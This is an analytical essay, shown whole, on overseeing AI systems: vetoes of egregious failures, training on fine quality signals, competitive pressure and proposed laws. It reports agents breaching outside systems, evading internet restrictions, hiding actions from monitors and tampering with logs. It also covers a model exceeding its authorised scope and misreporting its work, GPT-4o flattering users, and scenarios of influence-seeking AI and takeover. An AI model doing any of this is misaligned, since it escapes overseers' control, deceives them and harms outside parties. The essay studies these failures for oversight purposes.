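| Owner of the system learns of the breach | By 16 July, from its own detection | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI recognises its agents' part | 20 July | 11 August |
| Time from entry to OpenAI's recognition | 9 days | 54 days |
| Public learns of OpenAI's part | 21 July | 24 September |

The 54 days passed mainly because nobody was looking, so a better judge of outputs would not have shortened them. The alert of 27 June is more troubling for defenders of the veto, because people who could have stopped the run had evidence and let it continue. Their decision looks worse in hindsight, just as anaesthetists judged the same treatment more harshly when they knew it had ended badly. But a veto would have had to work at that moment, before anyone knew the outcome.

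OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This trades more false alarms for fewer misses. Thirty minutes would have been fast enough in July, when the agents worked for days, but might be too slow for a system that needed only ten minutes. Australia has accepted a recommendation to make companies report misaligned behaviour immediately, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Immediate reporting could remove most of the month between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the 54 days before the discovery.

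The attack on Hugging Face also gave overseers unusually many chances to notice it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July. If each of ten suspicious acts had an independent 30 per cent chance of leading to a shutdown, the agents would avoid a shutdown only about 3 per cent of the time. A single agent trying to stay hidden would give overseers fewer chances, and the agents in July did try to tamper with some logs.

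### Decline without a blatant act

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways AI could lead to disaster while giving evaluators little to veto beforehand. In one, people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. It is easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. As AI systems search through more strategies, they get better at the easier task faster than at the one people care about. In this scenario, companies increasingly profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and a police force reduces complaints by suppressing them and hiding its failures.

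Suppose the bank trains its software to raise customers' reported satisfaction. The software might learn to send a cheerful message just before each survey and bad news just after it. A reviewer would have no reason to block any of these messages, and the reports to management would show steady improvement. As in Christiano's low-stakes setting, no single decision matters much. People can correct a bad measure early on, but this gets harder as the systems shape more of the information people rely on. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

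The essay's other story does end in blatant acts. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, and these would score well because being useful is a good way to gain influence. They would usually behave impeccably. Occasionally one might fail openly, for example when an automated company takes its investors' money and disappears, and people would deal with that failure. Later, during a crisis such as a war or a large cyberattack, many systems might stop cooperating at once. Evaluators would recognise this failure immediately, but by then people would depend on the systems too heavily to recover.

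Christiano also warns that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would convince them to take stronger measures. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack expressed a similar worry on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

Christiano offered no measurements of how likely these scenarios are, and the events of 2026 fit them only in part. The July attack was a blatant warning, and OpenAI responded by temporarily pausing reinforcement learning on models it intended to release. That is some evidence that visible failures can lead a developer to act, but we can learn little from it about a decline without visible failures.

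### A wrong safety assessment without sabotage

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a more specific way disaster could happen. A developer uses AI agents to research how to make the next generation of agents safe. The agents and human researchers produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the agents' successor is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is reassuring enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the generation after it. The paper assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming and do not want to sabotage it.

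Their argument starts from the difficulty of the research. A developer can't safely put a powerful system in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does. Researchers must instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models deliberately made to misbehave, and then judge how much the results reveal about the real system. That judgement is hard to check, and people make systematic errors in it. Physicists also wrongly believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", but experiments eventually corrected them. A developer that relies on a false safety assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

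Errors in this research may also be unusually hard to see. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, in addition to those that survive training on human approval. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent's file name reveals to the model under test that the experiment is about scheming. Agents can also produce far more papers than people can read carefully. If agents begin to design the measures of safety too, a flaw in one measure will affect all later work that uses it.

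Even sound papers can add up to a false conclusion. Suppose a developer initially thinks a successor is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers then report favourable results, each of which would be three times as likely if the successor were safe. If the papers are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose that all the papers rest on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a probability a that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would produce the same favourable results as a safe one. After n papers, the odds of scheming are

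a + (1 − a) / 3ⁿ to 1.

If a is 10 per cent, ten papers leave the chance of scheming at about 9 per cent, and another hundred would hardly change it. The shared theory weakens the combined evidence from the papers, just as a shared blind spot weakens a group of detectors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the real pattern of shared assumptions would be much harder to map, because agents have the same weights and training data, and their human reviewers share biases.

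The developer can therefore end up confident and wrong even though nobody has lied and every paper is acceptable. A reviewer looking for egregious failures would find nothing to block. Reading only the most important papers would simplify the problem, but if an agent chooses them, the developer must trust its judgement on the kind of question that is hard to check. Debate may not be enough either, because it breaks a claim into a chain of deductions, while a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain and related pieces of evidence.

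Bowkis and colleagues support this with reasoning and examples, not with an experiment in which such an assessment went wrong. They acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because models state their intentions in their reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways; the agents that attacked Hugging Face did both.

A false assessment also does no damage until the developer acts on it. If the successor later tries to break into a computer, the developer could still veto the attempt. The argument is strongest if the assessment persuades the developer to give up its veto, or if the successor is capable enough to get around it.

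### Convincing work that is subtly wrong

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued in 2025 that errors of this kind are more likely to lead to disaster than scheming by early systems. He expects the greatest danger to come from a later, much stronger AI. In his scenario, a company uses an early system to work out how to make the stronger one safe, and the system produces work that looks good at first glance. The company's researchers lack the experience to see what is wrong with it. They believe they have solved the problem, let the AI improve itself further, and discover the mistake too late or not at all.

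Abram Demski, another researcher in the field, found this plausible from his own use of AI in mathematics. When he asked for a new proof, models tended to give him a convincing argument that subtly assumed what it was supposed to prove. Newer models made fewer obvious mistakes, so he took longer to find the flaw. This was in early 2025, and models have since become much better at mathematics. But safety assessments are harder to check than proofs, and Greenblatt's account of overselling suggests that the tendency persisted in 2026 on work that is hard to check.

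A critic of Demski's argument replied that an AI whose work is this poor is a weak AI, and that a system producing attractive nonsense would fail at something as ambitious as taking over the world. The critic also asked why the system's ideas for improving itself would work if its ideas for safety did not. On this view, the company would fill its servers with useless improvements, and nothing dangerous would follow.

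Demski answered that the two kinds of idea get different feedback. A company can test within days whether a change makes a model score higher, and discard the changes that don't, but it can't test so quickly whether a change will make the model dangerous several generations later. A system might therefore become very good at work with quick results while remaining poor at work whose results take longer to see. People who see it succeed at the first may assume it is equally reliable at the second. The system that gives the bad advice also doesn't have to take over itself, since its stronger successor could.

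This answers the part of the objection about the takeover, but the critic also argued that if the early system cannot solve the safety problem, people may build the stronger one anyway, whether the early system gives them a false solution or reports that it has none. Some people already believe they have solved the problem without AI's help. Demski conceded that his case depends partly on an honest "I don't know" being much better than a convincing mistake. That seems likely if the company would delay its plans in response, but doubtful otherwise.

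### Sorting harms by what would reveal them

These arguments conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different harms. These harms differ in whether a single output is enough to cause the harm and whether an informed evaluator, given the records and time to study them, would recognise it.

| Harm | Example | Veto | Quality judgement | Outcome monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output is enough, and the evaluator would recognise it | Code that sends the bank's reserves to a stranger | Helps most | Adds little | Usually comes too late |
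| One output is enough, and the evaluator would not recognise it | An assessment that wrongly clears a dangerous model | Doesn't help | Needed | Comes too late, unless release is gradual |
| Many outputs are needed, and the evaluator would recognise the pattern | Software that slightly favours some customers each day | Helps little | Helps, if it registers small differences | Helps most |
| Many outputs are needed, and the evaluator would not recognise the pattern | Software that manipulates customers into feeling satisfied | Doesn't help | Needed, but hard to obtain | Helps only if the software can't influence the measure |

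When a single recognisable act is enough to cause serious harm, recognising it late may not help. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in an August review, long after it happened, and the delay was tolerable only because the breach did little damage. If the bank's reserves were stolen, a review that late would identify the theft only after the money was gone. Being better at ranking designs would not help the bank stop the theft.

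Catching a wrong safety assessment requires someone who can tell whether it is sound, but they need not rank it against another. The developer could also refuse by default to release a model unless evaluators understand why it is safe. This would block a false assessment that nobody understood, but it would also block a correct one that nobody understood, and it would fail if evaluators only thought they understood. An assistant that pointed out the theory shared by all ten papers might help people recognise the error. Gradual release, starting with minor work that the developer can undo, also helps because the harm may then take many outputs instead of one, and there is time to measure the results.

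Harm that builds up over many outputs often shows in the totals, as it did in the Bristol inquiry. The bank could compare how long different groups of customers wait for payments and use the differences as a quality signal in training. A veto would help only if each output were unacceptable on its own. For instance, if the software stole a cent from every transfer, reviewers who examined a few transfers closely would soon find the theft and could block the software.

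The manipulated customers are the hardest to protect because the bank usually measures harm by customer satisfaction, which the software can influence. The bank could compare these customers with others who have never dealt with the software, or look at facts that a cheerful message doesn't change, such as how much they pay in fees and how many close their accounts. These checks work only while some customers remain outside the software's influence, and only if someone thinks to measure something other than satisfaction.

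## Competitive pressure to train on fine quality signals

AI developers have an incentive to measure customer satisfaction, as banks usually do, because satisfied customers bring in business. Even if vetoing egregious failures were enough to keep a system safe, a developer that did only that might lose customers to a rival whose outputs were slightly better. On this argument, competition makes coarse supervision unstable by pushing developers to train on the finest quality signal they can get, even for work that their evaluators are bad at judging.

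### Why a coarse standard may not last

Suppose two developers sell payment software to banks. Neither product steals or loses payments, so both pass the veto, but one wins most of the contracts because it settles transfers slightly faster and explains its charges more clearly. The other developer responds by paying experts to rank outputs and training on their preferences. Eventually the designs become too subtle for the experts to rank reliably. The developer still has a reason to continue, because a design that only looks better to the experts will probably look better to the banks' buyers too, and so will still sell.

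The pressure to train on fine judgements depends on how much developers pay for the resulting mistakes. Suppose the two developers split a $100 million market evenly, and either could take $10 million of sales from the other by being the only one to train this way. The training also causes $30 million of harm through errors that the experts miss, and the developer bears a fifth of that, or $6 million, in refunds and lost reputation. The first developer gains more than it loses, so it goes ahead. Its rival can win the $10 million back at the same cost, so it does the same. Each developer then has half the market again but is $6 million poorer, and other people bear $48 million of harm. If each developer had to bear half of the harm it caused, the training would cost it $15 million and neither would start.

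There is good evidence that small differences in quality matter commercially and that developers spend heavily on expert judgement. In one well-documented case, a developer trained on feedback that misled it. Nobody has shown that a developer relying on coarse vetoes would lose its market, so that claim is still an inference.

### Small leads on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website founded in 2023, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry model. A model that scores 17 points higher than another should win 52.4 per cent of their comparisons, excluding ties.

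Few users would notice such a difference, but it can move a model several places. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Developers also compete hard for first place. In November 2024, a Google model took the lead on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st.

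Some developers could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good models had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions also differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing among them may be genuine. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of another model, both strong candidates for release, they scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

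They also tested how much a developer could gain by training on the site's data. Increasing that data's share of a model's fine-tuning examples from zero to 70 per cent raised the model's win rate on a test resembling the leaderboard from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. The votes therefore partly reward qualities specific to the leaderboard.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same site, and they ran the training experiment themselves. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, but the estimate doesn't show that either company trained on the data. The private testing is better evidence of competitive pressure, because choosing the highest-scoring version is a form of optimisation even if no model trains on the votes.

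### A model that pleased its users

In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, partly on public approval. It had to withdraw the update because the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer, and that the update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

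OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a quality signal, rather than treating a thumbs-down as a veto. Each rating is crude, but the average of many can distinguish nearly identical models. If about 80 per cent of ratings are positive, a developer needs roughly 1.3 million ratings of each version to detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the time, so it could plausibly collect that many. But if users tend to prefer answers that agree with them, collecting more ratings only measures that preference more precisely.

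OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. The new version did well on automatic tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial measured much the same approval that training had rewarded, so it was poorly suited to exposing a model that had learned to win approval.

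The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

This is the clearest evidence that a developer will train on an unreliable quality signal and trust it over experts' doubts. It is weaker evidence about competition, since OpenAI's account doesn't mention rivals, and a company without rivals might also want to please its users. The case doesn't clearly favour a veto on egregious failures either, because most flattering answers would pass one and much of the harm was diffuse. OpenAI's safety checks could already block a release, but they focused on direct harm by malicious users. The company responded by saying it would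 also block releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good.

### The market for expert judgement

Developers also buy judgements from people who know more than the average user. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, recruits professionals to train and assess AI models. In early 2026 it was paying more than $1.5 million a day to contractors, including doctors and lawyers, who could earn up to $100 an hour. These figures come from Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Business Insider's reporting.

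Mercor had grown considerably by the middle of 2026. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, about 91 per cent of it from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*, a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. At $100 an hour, that would pay for about 4 million hours of work in six months, or more than 2 million assessments that take as long as those in GDPval.

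*Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Mercor's revenue suggests that the largest developers have so far agreed.

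Developers pay lawyers and doctors to assess the quality of answers, which shows that they are far from relying on a veto alone. This spending doesn't prove that they train on bad judgements, because a developer may hire specialists precisely to replace less reliable evaluators.

AI companies are also buying training environments, which are simulated workplaces or software where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe these environments as central to training at the leading companies. They cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. IEEE Spectrum puts the industry's investment in the billions.

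The market for training environments fits the veto proposal better, because an environment that scores a measured result supplies the outcome reward that the veto's supporters want to use for training ability. In July 2026, Mercor bought a company that designs environments, and some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback on certain tasks. Competition could therefore push developers to measure results more finely instead of asking evaluators for finer judgments. The pressure to use unreliable evaluators would then be strongest on hard-to-check tasks, where no environment can compute the right score.

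### Keeping AI to work that people can judge

The original post in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* argues that developers should avoid unreliable judgements by not building systems whose work people can't evaluate, such as an AI chief executive. It says developers should instead make AI reliable at simpler tasks that people can competently judge, alone or with conventional tools, and seek broad agreement against anything more ambitious.

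The post's main objection to AI-assisted evaluation is that it can be circular. If a system is safe because a safe assistant checked it, someone must first have built a safe assistant, and the author thinks nobody has. Restricting the tasks to ones people can check without such an assistant avoids this. Checking would still take a lot of human labour, so the author expects models would have to learn more from each judgement.

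The competitive objection is that someone else will build the more ambitious system. If one bank accepts only software that its engineers can follow, a rival may use software that engineers can't follow and offer faster, cheaper payments. The post accepts that this reasoning sometimes holds but warns against relying on it. At certain tipping points, one developer's choice can strongly affect what others consider normal. If only two companies still observe a restriction, the choice of either one may decide whether it survives, whereas a company that leaves a field of 50 competitors changes little.

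Commenters thought the restriction would also be hard to maintain for technical reasons. One argued that if developers kept building larger models and merely avoided training them to act, anyone who fine-tuned such a model could cause a catastrophe. Another described how a short program could turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. The author replied that somebody else would then be building the agent, which is close to conceding the objection.

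The commenter thought it more reasonable to ask developers to stop building such capable models. The author didn't see the two requests as rivals, because the success of both probably depended on whether people were worried enough and able to coordinate. But under the competition argument, developers lack that coordination. Until they have it, the restriction seems most practical where customers insist on work they can check, as a bank might if it had to account for every lost payment.

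### Two months' delay and a dropped pledge

Developers sometimes accept a veto that costs them money. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October and designed for complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer withholding a model on safety grounds.

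GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor in some respects. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between making a model persist when a task gets hard and keeping it from acting unsafely or without authorisation. Customers value persistence, so OpenAI gave up something it could have sold when it paused the release. But OpenAI judged the system as a whole, based partly on two safety tests in which the new model did worse than the old one, so the pause doesn't show that it stopped training on fine quality signals.

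The cancellation also set OpenAI back less than abandoning a line of models would have. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, just days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. OpenAI advertised that the model's documents and spreadsheets followed users' directions more closely, and that it beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. According to the competition argument, developers will sell small differences in quality like these.

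OpenAI's training pause that September was shorter still. On 20 September an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but Mint reports that OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run. It then paused training and other work with tools for its most capable models.

Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had cut off the models' internet access and fixed flaws that its agents had found while trying to escape. Later that month, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it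 had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This is unusually direct evidence for the competition argument, because the policy makes pausing depend on a rival's position. However, it is not an example of Anthropic releasing a model that it had judged unsafe.

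Together, the decisions suggest that developers will accept a coarse veto when the failure is plain and the delay is short. They are weaker evidence that a developer would accept a veto that kept it behind its rivals for a year. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, which makes sense if a shared pause hurts each company much less than pausing alone.

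### Rules that would impose a veto

A law could make the veto apply to every developer. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would give the US government this power. Anthropic has since sent Congress its own draft, which would grant a much narrower power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Department of Commerce could block a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of a disaster involving a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from its developer's control. The disaster would have to leave over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or cost upwards of $1 billion.

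Another bill, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model for dangerous abilities before its release, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An executive order from June offers developers a similar review, but it is voluntary.

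OpenAI has endorsed compulsory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer that already pays for careful testing has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay too. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, one author of a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, began revising it to add audits of AI systems that help build new models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any federal law as uncertain because Republicans hold the White House.

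No federal requirement of this kind had become law by late November. States have gone further, and Tam notes in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

The federal proposals focus on catastrophic risk, and as these accounts describe them, none would limit the feedback a developer may use in training. The flattering version of GPT-4o would have fallen far below the threshold in Anthropic's draft. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authority would have mattered only if it created a foreseeable risk of a very large cyberattack or an escape. Such a law could make releasing a catastrophically dangerous system equally costly for the two developers of payment software, but each could still gain $10 million by training on judgements its experts were not competent to make.
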